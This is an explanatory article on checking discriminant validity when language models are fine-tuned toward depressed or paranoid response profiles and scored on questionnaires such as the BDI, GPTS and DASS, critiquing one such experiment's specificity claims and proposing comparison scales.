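# Discriminant validity in model personality testing: checking that a trained profile raises its target scale and spares related ones

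## What the check asks, and the ideas it rests on

Personality testing of a language model means giving it a questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people and scoring its answers. Some researchers first train the model to choose the responses of a depressed, paranoid or narcissistic person, then give it the matching questionnaire and take a high score as a sign that the training worked. They also need evidence of discriminant validity, the principle that measures of different properties should give different results. For a trained model, this means checking whether the intended score rose while the scores on related questionnaires stayed low.

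Suppose that, after training, a model picks the most severe answer to nearly every question about sadness, guilt and fatigue on a depression questionnaire. It may have learned to answer as a depressed person would. It may instead have learned general gloom, in which case it will probably also agree that strangers are plotting against it, or a habit that has little to do with content, such as choosing the worst option on any list. The depression score would be the same in each case. A paranoia questionnaire helps because only depression-like answering should leave the paranoia score low. It is less useful for telling gloom from the worst-option habit, since both would raise the paranoia score.

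### Constructs and the two kinds of validity

A construct is the psychological property a questionnaire is meant to measure, such as depression or paranoia. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". An item is a single question or statement, and a scale is a set of items whose answers combine into one score. Most items here use a Likert format, in which the respondent chooses from an ordered series of numbered options, such as from "not at all" to "totally".

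An employer can check an aptitude test against how well people later do the job. There is no comparable standard for anxiety, so an anxiety test has to be judged by the whole pattern of its relations with other measures. Cronbach and Meehl illustrated this with an imaginary test X, which correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of a student's tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. (A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together.) These high correlations alone could not rule out the possibility that X measures academic aspiration, but negligible correlations with social class, vocational aim and value-orientation make that possibility fairly safe to reject.

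Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this reasoning into two requirements for a new test. It needs convergent validity, which is agreement between different measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity, which is separation between measures of different constructs. They argued that a test can fail because it correlates too highly with tests it was meant to differ from. Their reason was partly that anyone who proposes a construct has in mind some difference from the constructs already in use, and somebody has to verify that difference.

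A classic example of a test that failed discriminant validation is the social intelligence test that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but the subtest on sense of humour correlated 0.48 with a comprehension subtest from a test of general mental alertness. The social intelligence subtests had at least as much in common with ordinary ability tests of similar form as with each other, and the data gave no support to social intelligence as a separate dimension.

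The form of a test matters because every test is what Campbell and Fiske call a "trait-method unit", meaning that its score reflects both the construct and how the questions are asked. Someone who tends to agree with statements, or to take extreme positions, will do so across questionnaires, and two scales can correlate for that reason alone. This kind of tendency is called a response style, and a trained model's habit of choosing the worst option is an example.

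### Three questionnaires

In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) trained some models towards depression and others towards paranoia, and tested them with three questionnaires commonly used in clinical work or research.

The Beck Depression Inventory (BDI), first published in 1961, has 21 items, each with a graded set of statements scored from 0 to 3. In the example on the University of Wisconsin's *Beck Depression Inventory (BDI)* page, "I do not feel sad" scores 0, "I feel sad" scores 1, and stronger statements score higher. Other topics include pessimism, guilt, self-dislike, crying, poor sleep, lost appetite and lost libido. The total score ranges from 0 to 63. According to CamCOPS's *Beck Depression Inventory (BDI)*, a documentation page for clinical data-collection software, the 1961 original covers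 how the person feels "right now", the 1979 revision covers the past week, and the BDI-II of 1996 covers the past two weeks.

The Green et al. Paranoid Thoughts Scale (GPTS), from 2008, has 32 items in two parts of 16. Part A covers ideas of reference, the belief that neutral events or other people's remarks are about oneself. Part B covers ideas of persecution, the belief that others intend harm, with items such as "I was convinced there was a conspiracy against me". In the pilot trial *Cognitive behavioural treatment of insomnia in individuals with persistent persecutory delusions*, patients rated each item for the past month from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("totally"), so scores on each part could range from 16 to 80.

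The GPTS has a weakness relevant to any claim about separation. Freeman, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *The revised Green et al., Paranoid Thoughts Scale (R-GPTS)*, analysed the complete answers of 1,212 people and found that Part A did not form a single scale. Only 10 of its 16 items formed a distinct group, while four fitted equally well with the persecution items and two fitted only with those. The paper recommends a revised 18-item version with answers from 0 to 4, but Milano and Marocco cite the 2008 original.

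The Depression Anxiety Stress Scales (DASS) are three separate scales with 14 items each, or seven each in the short form. UNSW's *Overview of the DASS and its uses* says the depression scale covers hopelessness, self-deprecation and lack of interest, among other things. The anxiety scale emphasizes physical symptoms such as dry mouth and trembling, but also includes worry and panic. The stress scale covers irritability, impatience and difficulty relaxing. People rate how much each statement applied to them over the past week, from 0 to 3. UNSW describes depression, anxiety and stress as related states. The DASS depression scale also overlaps heavily with the BDI, so "a DASS score" is hard to interpret unless the researcher names the scale.

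All of these questionnaires are written for people with a recent past, and many of their items, such as those about a dry mouth, apply only to someone with a body. A language model has neither. Milano and Marocco acknowledge that nobody has validated the questionnaires for artificial agents, and they treat the results as structured probes rather than clinical measurements.

### How a language model takes a questionnaire

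A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters such as the digit 3. Given some text, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these numbers into next-token probabilities, which add up to 1. To write a sentence, the program running the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

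Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. It adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the wanted continuation of each example more probable. The examples might be everyday situations, each with a numbered list of possible reactions, and the wanted continuation might always be the number of a withdrawn or self-blaming reaction. After enough examples, the model tends to choose such reactions. The questionnaire tests whether this preference extends to questions outside the training set.

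To give a model a questionnaire, the researcher puts the instructions, an item and the numbered answers into the model's input and looks at which number comes next. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, did this with 17 models and questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They presented each item on its own so that earlier items could not influence later ones. They then took the chosen number from each written reply and averaged the numbers into a score. Milano and Marocco instead used the probabilities of the answer tokens. With either procedure, a score of 3 on the sadness item reflects how the model continues a particular piece of text, not a memory of having been sad.

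### Discriminant validity and training specificity

In research on people, discriminant validity is a property of a questionnaire, and researchers look for it in correlations across many respondents. Rek (2025) and four co-authors tested a German translation of the revised GPTS on 601 people, who also filled in a second paranoia measure and the short DASS. The two parts of the GPTS correlated 0.48 and 0.43 with the other paranoia measure, and significantly less with depression and anxiety. *Translation and Validation of the French Version* (Latteur, Larøi and Bortolon, 2022) used a different comparison with 600 people. The total paranoia score correlated 0.60 with a questionnaire on delusional ideas and −0.30 with one on positive outlook. If the paranoia items had measured only gloom, the second correlation should have been much more negative.

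These correlations describe how people who differ from one another line up on two scales. Nobody in the calculation has to change.

In an experiment with a trained model, the researcher measures change by comparing scores before and after training, or by comparing the trained model with a control. The target scale is the questionnaire for the construct that the training was meant to change. The comparison scales are questionnaires that measure different constructs, and their scores should stay low. Training specificity is the extent to which training moved the target scale more than the comparison scales. It is a property of the intervention for a given model and set of scales. It is not a correlation, because a single model supplies one score per scale, and a correlation can't be calculated from one pair of scores.

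Either property can hold without the other, as an invented example shows. Four people fill in two sets of questionnaires, A and B. Each set has a depression scale and a paranoia scale, both scored from 0 to 50. One model answers set A and another answers set B, each before and after training towards depression.

| Scale | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Correlation across people | Model before | Model after |
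|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A, depression | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 0.00 | 10 | 42 |
| Set A, paranoia | 30 | 10 | 40 | 20 | | 10 | 40 |
| Set B, depression | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 0.99 | 10 | 42 |
| Set B, paranoia | 12 | 19 | 31 | 38 | | 10 | 12 |

In set A, a person's depression score doesn't predict their paranoia score, so the questionnaires clearly separate the two constructs. The training still raised both scores by 30 points or more. In set B, the two scales rank the four people in the same order, with nearly the same gaps between them, so these answers give no evidence that the scales measure different things. Yet the training raised depression by 32 points and paranoia by 2.

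The second result has a plausible explanation. People can be depressed and mistrustful together because the same misfortunes brought on both. The model has had no misfortunes and responds to wording, so training can teach it to give severe answers to sentences about guilt and tiredness without changing its answers to sentences about conspiracies.

Milano and Marocco put training specificity and discriminant validity under one heading, "Symptom Specificity and Discriminant Validity". A trained profile is a model's set of scores across several scales after fine-tuning towards one construct. Milano and Marocco read the different shapes of their trained profiles as confirming discriminant validity. The shapes can be evidence of training specificity, which is an interesting finding in its own right and the one the experiment set out to test, but they cannot confirm discriminant validity in the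 classical sense.

The classical kind of evidence requires a sample of respondents, and it is unclear what that sample would be for language models. Jung and colleagues point out that researchers have not settled whether a model counts as one individual or as a population. They treated each of their 17 models as an individual and left out factor analysis and the usual statistic for consistency among items, because both depend on a properly constructed sample.

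Training specificity has a precedent in the older literature. Cronbach and Meehl considered a retest after an experimental intervention more powerful than a retest after uncontrolled experience. One of their examples is close to a trained profile in reverse. The psychologist Stanley Porteus found that patients who had undergone brain surgery did worse on his maze test but no worse on conventional verbal tests, and concluded that the maze was the better measure of planfulness. Another example is coaching. A test has some claim to measure intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the test score, but a poor claim if only the score improves. Fine-tuning a model on multiple-choice questions and then testing it with more of them clearly risks improving only the test score.

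Porteus assumed that the surgery harmed planning and asked which test detected the harm. Researchers who train models work in the other direction, using tests to find out what the training changed, so they need to know what the tests measure. For people, decades of correlations at least partly establish this. For models, both the effects of the training and the meaning of the tests are unsettled. When a comparison scale rises, the training may have changed more than its target, or the scale may not measure in a model what it measures in people, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

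## An experiment that trained depression and paranoia separately

In an experiment published in May 2026, Milano and Marocco gave each trained model both the depression questionnaire (BDI) and the paranoia questionnaire (GPTS). The BDI was therefore the target scale for the depressed models and a comparison scale for the paranoid ones, and the GPTS was the reverse. This crossed design shows how high each score can rise when a model is trained on that trait, and how far it moves when the model is trained on the other.

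### The training data

Milano and Marocco used a language model to write the training data, 1,000 everyday scenarios for each condition. The scenarios were based on criteria in the DSM-5, the diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association. The depression scenarios followed the criteria for major depressive disorder, and the paranoia scenarios followed those for paranoid personality disorder, a lasting pattern of distrust. Each scenario offered four reactions, two adaptive and two maladaptive.

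In an invented scenario in the same style, a colleague invites you to a party on Friday. The options are (1) accept and offer to bring food, (2) stay in bed that evening, (3) suggest lunch on another day, and (4) ignore the invitation because nobody would enjoy your company. During training for depression, the model receives the scenario and the options, and the target output is a single number, either 2 or 4, so the model never has to write about how it feels.

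Milano and Marocco stress that the data consisted mainly of actions and interpretations of events, and that they did not explicitly train the models on feelings. Many BDI items do ask about feelings, so a high BDI score means that the preference has spread from withdrawn behaviour to statements of sadness and guilt. This spread may be small, because the BDI has items on low mood, guilt, tiredness and changes in sleep and appetite, which are all among the DSM-5 criteria for major depressive disorder.

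For paranoia, the diagnosis and the questionnaire match less closely. *Changes of intuition in paranoid personality disorder* lists seven features from the DSM-5: expecting deliberate harm from others, doubting their loyalty, avoiding confiding in them, reading insults into ambiguous remarks, bearing grudges, seeing attacks on one's character, and suspecting a partner of infidelity. Milano and Marocco drew on five of the seven. The intuition article also describes a proposed continuum from mild paranoid tendencies, through the personality disorder, to psychotic illness with persecutory delusions.

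The persecution half of the GPTS falls towards the severe end of that continuum. Freeman and colleagues analysed answers to it from more than 10,000 people and found that even weak agreement with the item about a conspiracy indicated well above-average paranoia. A model that has learned to read ordinary events suspiciously will score high only if it also accepts statements that the average person hardly endorses.

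### The models and the training method

Milano and Marocco trained two models from 2024, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct. Anyone can download these models, which makes this kind of training possible. They have about 8 billion and 14 billion weights, so they are small compared with the leading models of late 2026.

The training method was LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. A language model stores most of its weights in large matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA learns two much thinner matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, the adapter has about 131,000 numbers to learn for this matrix, less than 1% as many. The depressed, paranoid and healthy versions of a model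 therefore share all their original weights and differ only in their adapters.

Training ran for three epochs, or passes through the data. Milano and Marocco also made a healthy-trained baseline by training the same model in the same way to choose the adaptive reactions. Practice at answering numbered lists might change how a model handles any questionnaire, and the baseline helps control for this because it had the same practice. But healthy training may push scores below those of the original model, and the gap between the depressed and healthy versions would then exaggerate the effect of the depression training. The main results table has no row for the original models, so the size of any such exaggeration is unknown.

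### The scores on depression and paranoia

Each score is the average probability, from 0 to 1, that a model gave to the pathological answer. The results for the Qwen models are below. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, which give a range of plausible values for each average.

| Qwen model | BDI (depression) | GPTS (paranoia) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.13 [0.09, 0.17] | 0.15 [0.11, 0.19] |
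| Depressed | 0.88 [0.80, 0.96] | 0.26 [0.19, 0.33] |
| Paranoid | 0.23 [0.14, 0.32] | 0.92 [0.88, 0.96] |

Compared with the healthy model, the depressed model scored 0.75 higher on depression and 0.11 higher on paranoia, while the paranoid model scored 0.77 higher on paranoia and 0.10 higher on depression.

The two trained models are much stronger evidence together than either would be alone. If Milano and Marocco had trained only the depressed model, its low paranoia score would have had another plausible explanation. Statements about conspiracies are extreme, and perhaps no amount of training on everyday choices would get a model to endorse them. The paranoid model scored 0.92 on the same questionnaire, which rules this out. The depressed model's score of 0.88 on the BDI likewise shows that this kind of training can produce a high score there. A general shift towards negative answers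 doesn't explain why each model scored high only on its own questionnaire, because the control model that Milano and Marocco trained on general negativity scored high on both.

The comparison scores are low, but both rose. The depressed model's interval for paranoia begins at 0.19, where the healthy model's ends, so a small real rise is likely. The paranoid model's rise on depression is about as large but less certain, because its interval overlaps the healthy model's.

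A score of 0.92 means that the model puts 92% of its probability on the suspicious option, so it is very consistent in its choice. Milano and Marocco describe a forced choice between two options for paranoia, whereas people rate each GPTS item on five steps. Freeman and colleagues found that patients with persecutory delusions averaged 58.7 on the persecution half of the GPTS, about two-thirds of the way up its range. The model's score does not measure severity or how strongly a belief is held, so the clinical cut-offs for people cannot be applied to it.

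For Llama, Milano and Marocco report that the paranoid version gave threatening interpretations an average probability of 89%, against 18% for the healthy version. The depressed version also differed clearly from the healthy one on the BDI, so training moved the target scores in both model families. The table that shows target and comparison scores side by side, with intervals, covers only Qwen.

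### The charts and the anxiety score

Milano and Marocco also present the profiles as radar charts, in which each scale has its own axis running out from a common centre. A selective profile appears as a spike along one axis. The figures they quote with these charts differ from the table:

| Model and scale | Quoted with the charts | Table (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed model, depression | above 0.95 | 0.88 |
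| Depressed model, paranoia | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Depressed model, anxiety | 0.80 | none |
| Paranoid model, depression | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Paranoid model, paranoia | above 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Paranoid model, anxiety | "moderate" | none |

The charts and the table agree well enough for the paranoid model. For the depressed model, the charts give a paranoia score of 0.15, which is outside the table's interval of 0.19 to 0.33 and equal to the healthy Qwen model's score in the table. A reader who saw only the charts could conclude that depression training left paranoia unchanged, but the table suggests a modest rise.

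One possible explanation is that the radar charts show Llama. Milano and Marocco name the model in the captions of their word-probability charts, but not in the captions of the radar charts or in the text that gives these scores. A paranoia score "above 0.90" fits Qwen's 0.92 better than Llama's 89%, if the Llama figure comes from the same test, but a depression score above 0.95 fits Qwen's 0.88 poorly. The charts may also use a different calculation. For now, the table is the safer source because it names the model and gives intervals.

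Milano and Marocco report the anxiety score, which they took from the DASS, only with the charts. They call the depressed model's 0.80 "moderate", which is too mild a word for a score four-fifths of the way up the scale and much closer to the model's depression score than to its paranoia score. If anxiety counts as a comparison scale, the depressed profile did not spare it.

Some rise in anxiety was to be expected. *ALIGNS* (2025), a study that used a language model to map relations among psychological measures, compared the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of 31 anxiety items and 35 depression items. The average correlation between an anxiety item and a depression item was 0.68, not far below the 0.75 among anxiety items and 0.78 among depression items. Because the wording is so similar, training that changes answers to one set will probably change answers to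 the other. Similar wording is a less obvious explanation for the rise in the paranoid model's anxiety, which reached a level that Milano and Marocco call moderate, without giving a number. The anxiety scale may be measuring a general distress that both kinds of training produced.

### What Milano and Marocco conclude

In their abstract, Milano and Marocco claim "partial specificity" and describe the models' response tendencies as dissociable, meaning that one can change without the other. They make a stronger claim in their results section, where they write that the training disentangles comorbidities (disorders that tend to occur together) and that the models generalize "without leaking into unrelated symptom clusters".

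The abstract has the better wording. The training separated depression and paranoia to a large degree, in both directions, but the depressed Qwen model's paranoia score probably rose a little, and its anxiety score rose substantially. The stronger sentence could be defended if anxiety counts as related to depression and so is not an unrelated cluster. That reading would be hard to reconcile with the claim about comorbidities, because anxiety is exactly the kind of accompanying problem that the training would have had to avoid producing.

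Milano and Marocco also argue that the training changed how the models generally interpret the world. Their evidence includes the trained models' completions of open-ended sentences and the differences between these models and one that was only instructed to act paranoid. They did not examine what changed inside the models, and they leave open whether the changes last or whether further training could reverse them.

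### Synthetic data and the missing clinical check

Milano and Marocco acknowledge that their scenarios reflect the assumptions of the model that wrote them, possibly including stereotypes of mental illness, and lack the variety of real patients' lives. They also acknowledge that no clinician checked the labels and that no one measured how far independent judges would agree on them. They defend the synthetic scenarios as a deliberate choice to give up clinical realism for experimental control.

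The missing check matters for specificity. Staying home from a party can be a sign of low energy or of fear of the other guests, so a clinician might assign it to either depression or paranoia. Ambiguous options like this would make the two training sets more alike and the profiles less selective. Stereotypes would have the opposite effect. If the generating model wrote depressed characters who are only ever tired and sad, and paranoid ones who are only ever suspicious, the training sets would be easier to tell apart than depressed and paranoid people are, and the clean separation in the scores would be partly due to the stereotypes.

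A later experiment added a clinical check. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events. Each training set expressed one belief about oneself, either that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the positive opposite of one of these. Clinicians wrote a new questionnaire to test the models, with 96 situations and six possible replies to each, one per belief. Nine clinically trained raters who did not know the intended answers matched 79.5% of the replies to the right belief, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing. This check covered only the questionnaire. A language model wrote the training replies, as in Milano and Marocco's experiment, and automated filters screened them, although the situations were adapted from a psychiatrist's real cases.

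Among the negative beliefs, the raters most often confused "worthless" with "unlovable". When Wu and colleagues trained models on "unlovable", choices of "worthless" rose by 13.7 percentage points and choices of "unlovable" by only 9.5. For the other five beliefs, the trained belief rose most. Given the raters' confusion, the result for "unlovable" may reflect how hard the two beliefs are to tell apart in writing, even for clinicians, rather than a failure of the training.

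Wu and colleagues also gave their models established self-report scales, which are answered with ratings. The trained models' ratings moved in a generally positive or negative direction and did not separate worth, connection and competence, even though the same training had produced belief-specific choices on the new questionnaire. Milano and Marocco did separate depression from paranoia with established questionnaires, but those two differ much more in content than feeling worthless and feeling unlovable do. How selective a trained model looks can therefore depend on the test and on how similar the constructs are, as well as on the training.

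## Choosing the comparison scales and stating the expected pattern

Training a model towards depression will probably look selective if the comparison questionnaire measures fear of flying, and much less so if it measures anxiety. Researchers should therefore choose the comparison scales before training and write down which scores they expect to rise, which may rise a little and which should stay the same. Without a written prediction, they can explain any result afterwards. They could attribute a rise in anxiety to the fact that depressed people are often anxious too, or credit precise training if anxiety stays low.

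### Which scales to include

A reasonable minimum for a depression-trained model is the target scale and four others: a second depression questionnaire, and measures of a closely related construct such as anxiety, a less closely related one such as paranoia, and one almost unrelated to depression in people.

The second depression questionnaire shows whether the rise extends beyond the wording of the first. Milano and Marocco could have used the DASS depression scale for this, but they report no score for it. They also don't say whether their DASS "Anxiety" score excludes the depression and stress items. If it includes them, those items would account for part of any rise in a depressed model's score.

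Depression questionnaires differ in the symptoms they cover, which makes them less interchangeable than their names suggest. In *Observer-Independent Assessment of Content Overlap in Mental Health Questionnaires*, Böke, Hacker and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-3.5 to sort the items of seven depression questionnaires by symptom. They measured the overlap between each pair with the Jaccard index, which is the number of symptoms that both questionnaires cover divided by the number that at least one covers. If one covers 12 symptoms, another covers 15, and they share 10, the index is 10/17, or 0.59. The index averaged 0.574 across the seven questionnaires and 0.549 for the BDI-II.

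A good second questionnaire shares the main symptoms with the first but differs on some of the others. The CES-D, a 20-item self-report scale, would be suitable. It covers 15 of the 20 symptoms that GPT-3.5 found across the set, and its average overlap is 0.601. The Hamilton scale has the lowest overlap, 0.445, but an observer fills it in, so its items don't suit a model answering as the respondent.

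Grandiosity, an inflated sense of one's own importance or powers, is a good candidate for the most distant scale. *Characterization of Psychotic Experiences in Adolescence Using the Specific Psychotic Experiences Questionnaire* (Ronald, Sieradzka and colleagues, 2013) analysed answers from about 4,700 adolescents aged 16 in England and Wales. Grandiosity correlated only 0.10 with paranoia, and its correlations with self-rated depression and anxiety were no stronger than 0.11.

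Unlike a paranoia scale, a grandiosity scale can also distinguish general gloom from a habit of picking the most severe option. The habit should raise the grandiosity score, while gloom should lower it or leave it unchanged, because a gloomy respondent has no reason to agree that they are exceptional.

Correlations among people are not enough to identify a distant scale, though. In the same teenagers, a measure of anhedonia (loss of pleasure) was about as weakly related to self-rated depression as grandiosity was. But anhedonia is a core symptom of depression, and Milano and Marocco used it to write their training scenarios, so an anhedonia scale would almost certainly rise in the trained model.

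A scale that measures the opposite of the target trait is also closely related to it. In *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025) had language models estimate people's depression from interviews. They counted the estimates' negative correlations with life satisfaction and emotional stability as evidence of discriminant validity. But depressed people should be less satisfied with their lives, so these correlations are closer to convergent evidence. A researcher who trains a depressed profile and includes a life-satisfaction scale should predict that scores on it will fall.

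### How closely the constructs go together in people

Paranoia is at a middle distance from depression because depressed, anxious and suspicious answers tend to come from the same people. How strong the tendency is depends on the sample and the questionnaires:

| Sample | Depression and anxiety | Depression and paranoia | Anxiety and paranoia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 601 German adults (Rek) | not reported in the text | below 0.48 (reference) and 0.43 (persecution) | below 0.48 (reference) and 0.43 (persecution) |
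| 663 adults online (Rossi-Goldthorpe and colleagues) | about 0.81 (calculated) | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| About 4,700 16-year-olds (Ronald and colleagues) | not reported in the text | above 0.4 | above 0.4 |

The German figures from Rek are the GPTS's correlations with another paranoia measure. They are upper limits because the GPTS's correlations with depression and anxiety were lower, though the difference was least certain for persecution and anxiety.

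The online sample comes from Rossi-Goldthorpe, Leong and colleagues (2021), in *Paranoia, self-deception and overconfidence*, who used the BDI, the Beck Anxiety Inventory and the revised GPTS. They do not print the correlation between depression and anxiety, but their other figures imply about 0.81. They also calculated partial correlations, which estimate how closely two scores go together among people with the same score on a third. For depression (D) and paranoia (P), with anxiety (A) held constant, the formula is

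(r_DP − r_DA × r_AP) / √((1 − r_DA²)(1 − r_AP²)),

where r_DP is the ordinary correlation between depression and paranoia, and so on. With the values in the table, this gives (0.53 − 0.81 × 0.61) / 0.46, or about 0.07. In other words, among equally anxious people in this sample, the more depressed ones were hardly more paranoid. Anxiety and paranoia still correlated 0.37 when depression was held constant.

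Training could therefore raise a model's paranoia by raising its anxiety, which is another reason to include an anxiety scale. Anxiety may also be more closely related to paranoia than depression is, so a researcher who trains a paranoid model should expect a larger change on the anxiety scale than on the BDI.

Careless answers may have inflated some of these correlations. Most people score near zero on a paranoia scale, so someone who clicks at random scores fairly high on it and on the other scales. Rossi-Goldthorpe and colleagues acknowledge that their high scorers may have been inattentive, but think this unlikely. Rek's team removed 80 of 681 respondents for failing attention checks, answering implausibly fast or giving long runs of identical answers.

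### The general factor of psychopathology

Some psychologists explain such correlations with a general factor of psychopathology, often called *p*. They propose that people differ in an overall liability to mental disorder, which raises scores on many scales, and that each scale also reflects something specific to it. In the simplest version, a scale's loading is its correlation with the general factor, and the correlation between any two scales is the product of their loadings.

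Loadings of 0.84 for depression, 0.97 for anxiety and 0.63 for paranoia reproduce the three correlations in the online sample. For example, the correlation between depression and paranoia is the product of their loadings, 0.84 × 0.63 = 0.53. With these loadings, the anxiety scale is almost a measure of the general factor itself, which fits the finding that depression and paranoia have little in common once anxiety is held constant. But the good fit doesn't test the theory, because it was practically guaranteed with three loadings to adjust and only three correlations to match. Testing the theory would require many more scales.

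*Paranoia as a deficit in non-social belief updating* reports a similar pattern in 72 people. The study used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. A sum with similar weights for anxiety, depression and paranoia captured 82.3% of the variance in the three scores. If three standardized scales all have the same correlation r with each other, this share is (1 + 2r)/3, so 82.3% corresponds to correlations of about 0.73.

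The same paper offers an explanation that doesn't require a general liability. Depression and anxiety may foster paranoia, which may in turn make people depressed and anxious. A shared response style could also contribute. Correlations collected at one time can't distinguish between these accounts. The grandiosity results from Ronald and colleagues also show that not all symptoms rise and fall together.

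The general factor is a reason to expect spillover in trained models, but it does not firmly predict it, because the theory is about differences between people rather than change within one person. However, language models have learned from a lot of text by and about people who have several of these problems at once. If training a model on depressed choices moves it towards "a person who is unwell" in general, its anxiety and paranoia scores should rise too.

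### Zero spillover or human-like spillover

Whether such a rise is a failure depends on what the model is for. A researcher who wants precise control, for instance to study how depressed choices alone affect a model's language, wants the comparison scales to stay flat. A researcher who wants to simulate patients needs the model to show the other problems that patients have. For example, *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) simulates patients by prompting a language model to write conversations between a therapist and a patient with a given level of depression.

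Two invented models show how the standards conflict. The figures are changes from the healthy-trained baseline, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Depression | Anxiety | Paranoia | Precise control | Simulated patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +0.70 | +0.02 | +0.01 | passes | fails |
| Model B | +0.70 | +0.50 | +0.20 | fails | passes |

Model A is severely depressed and completely calm, which suits an experiment but would be odd in a patient. Model B resembles many depressed people, so researchers can't use it to isolate the effects of depression. A researcher who hasn't chosen a standard can present either model as a success.

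Milano and Marocco lean towards precise control, and by that standard the depressed model's anxiety score of 0.80 is a defect. But they also hope such models will serve as testbeds for computational psychiatry, which studies mental disorders with formal models. For that purpose, the same score could be a strength.

Even with patients as the standard, the expected scores remain uncertain because patients differ. Rek's 102 inpatients with persistent depression were not noticeably more suspicious than average, although correlations in the general population suggest that a depressed person would be. They averaged 4.29 out of 40 on persecution, compared with 3.71 for 204 members of the public of similar age and sex, and 8.00 out of 32 on ideas of reference, compared with 6.40. These gaps are about a tenth and a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how far individuals spread around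 the average.

The study excluded patients with psychosis, which probably removed some of the most paranoid people, and the two groups differed in education. Even so, a flat paranoia score would be quite realistic in a model of these inpatients and less so in a model of depressed people in general. The prediction therefore has to specify which population the model is supposed to resemble. A later comparison with human slopes, meaning how much one score typically rises with another, requires the same choice of population.

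### Items that belong to more than one disorder

Some spillover comes from overlap between the questionnaires. The DSM-5 criteria for major depression and generalized anxiety disorder both include tiredness, poor sleep and poor concentration, so questionnaires for the two disorders can contain nearly identical items. A 20-item anxiety questionnaire might have four such items. If depression training raises the model's average score on those four from 0.1 to 0.9 and leaves the other 16 unchanged, the average for the whole questionnaire rises by 0.16, even though the model shows no more of the symptoms specific to anxiety.

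The BDI and the GPTS have less in common, but they still overlap. The BDI-II has an item on feeling punished, a topic that Böke and colleagues found in none of the other six depression questionnaires. A model trained to expect harm from others could well score high on that item. If the version that Milano and Marocco used has such an item, it may have contributed to the paranoid Qwen model's rise of 0.10 on depression. It can't explain the whole rise, since one item out of 21 can add at most about 0.05 to the average.

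Before training, researchers can mark the items that the target and comparison scales share, then report each comparison score with and without them. If the rise in a comparison score disappears without those items, the overlap explains it. Removing shared symptoms won't deal with items that are worded similarly but cover different symptoms, and *ALIGNS* found high similarity between anxiety and depression items.

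### When the training data cover the test

Overlap between the training data and the target scale makes training look more successful than it was. For each depression scenario, Milano and Marocco's program picked one of six symptoms at random (depressed mood, anhedonia, slowed movement, fatigue, worthlessness or indecisiveness) and put its definition into the instructions for the generating model. All but slowed movement have an obvious counterpart on the BDI, which covers sadness, loss of pleasure, tiredness, self-dislike and difficulty with decisions. The model wasn't trained on the BDI itself, but it was trained to choose the reactions of someone with many of the symptoms the BDI covers.

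Psychologists use the term criterion contamination for a related problem, in which the outcome a method is supposed to predict comes partly from the same information as the prediction. Li and colleagues measured its effect with 110 volunteers recruited at a university. Each volunteer gave a life-history interview about work, relationships, health and plans, then answered ten diagnostic questions on depression. The researchers asked language models to estimate the diagnostic score from the transcripts.

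GPT-4 Turbo's estimates from the diagnostic interview correlated 0.90 with the interview's score, which is unsurprising because the transcript contained the answers that produced the score. Its estimates from the life-history interview correlated 0.57 with the same score. When Li and colleagues compared both sets of estimates with a separate depression questionnaire, the PHQ-9, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.53 for the diagnostic interview and 0.55 for the life-history interview. They conclude that the 0.90 correlation measures how well a model agrees with another rater of the same material, not how well it detects depression.

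The parallel with trained models is imperfect because Li and colleagues studied models that rate people, and both the estimate and the score came from the same spoken answers. In Milano and Marocco's experiment, the training scenarios and the BDI share a list of symptoms rather than sentences. This contamination is weaker, but a high BDI score still overstates how far the depressed pattern would carry over to a test with different content. The extreme case would be to train a model on the conversations in *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* and then give it the BDI-II, since the prompt for those conversations lists all 21 BDI-II symptoms.

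An easy way to find out how much the overlap matters is to score the target scale's trained and untrained symptoms separately. The BDI also covers sleep, appetite, libido and suicidal thoughts, none of which is among the six training symptoms. If a trained model chooses severe answers on these items too, the training has affected more than the symptoms it covered. If scores rise only on trained symptoms, such as sadness and tiredness, the claim should be limited to those symptoms. Li and colleagues ran a similar check because their life-history interview included questions on sleep and eating. They left out one symptom at a time, and the correlations barely changed.

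A second depression questionnaire guards against dependence on the BDI's wording, but its help here is limited because most depression questionnaires cover the core symptoms that also appear in the DSM-5.

### A prediction table for a depression-trained model

The table below shows what a researcher might write down before training on Milano and Marocco's six symptoms. The numbers are changes in the average probability (0 to 1) of the symptomatic answers from the healthy-trained baseline. The limits are illustrative, and a real study should base them on how much spillover is acceptable for the planned use. The column for the simulated patient assumes a depressed adult from the general population. It gives only directions and rough sizes, because correlations among people don't translate directly into a model's answer probabilities.

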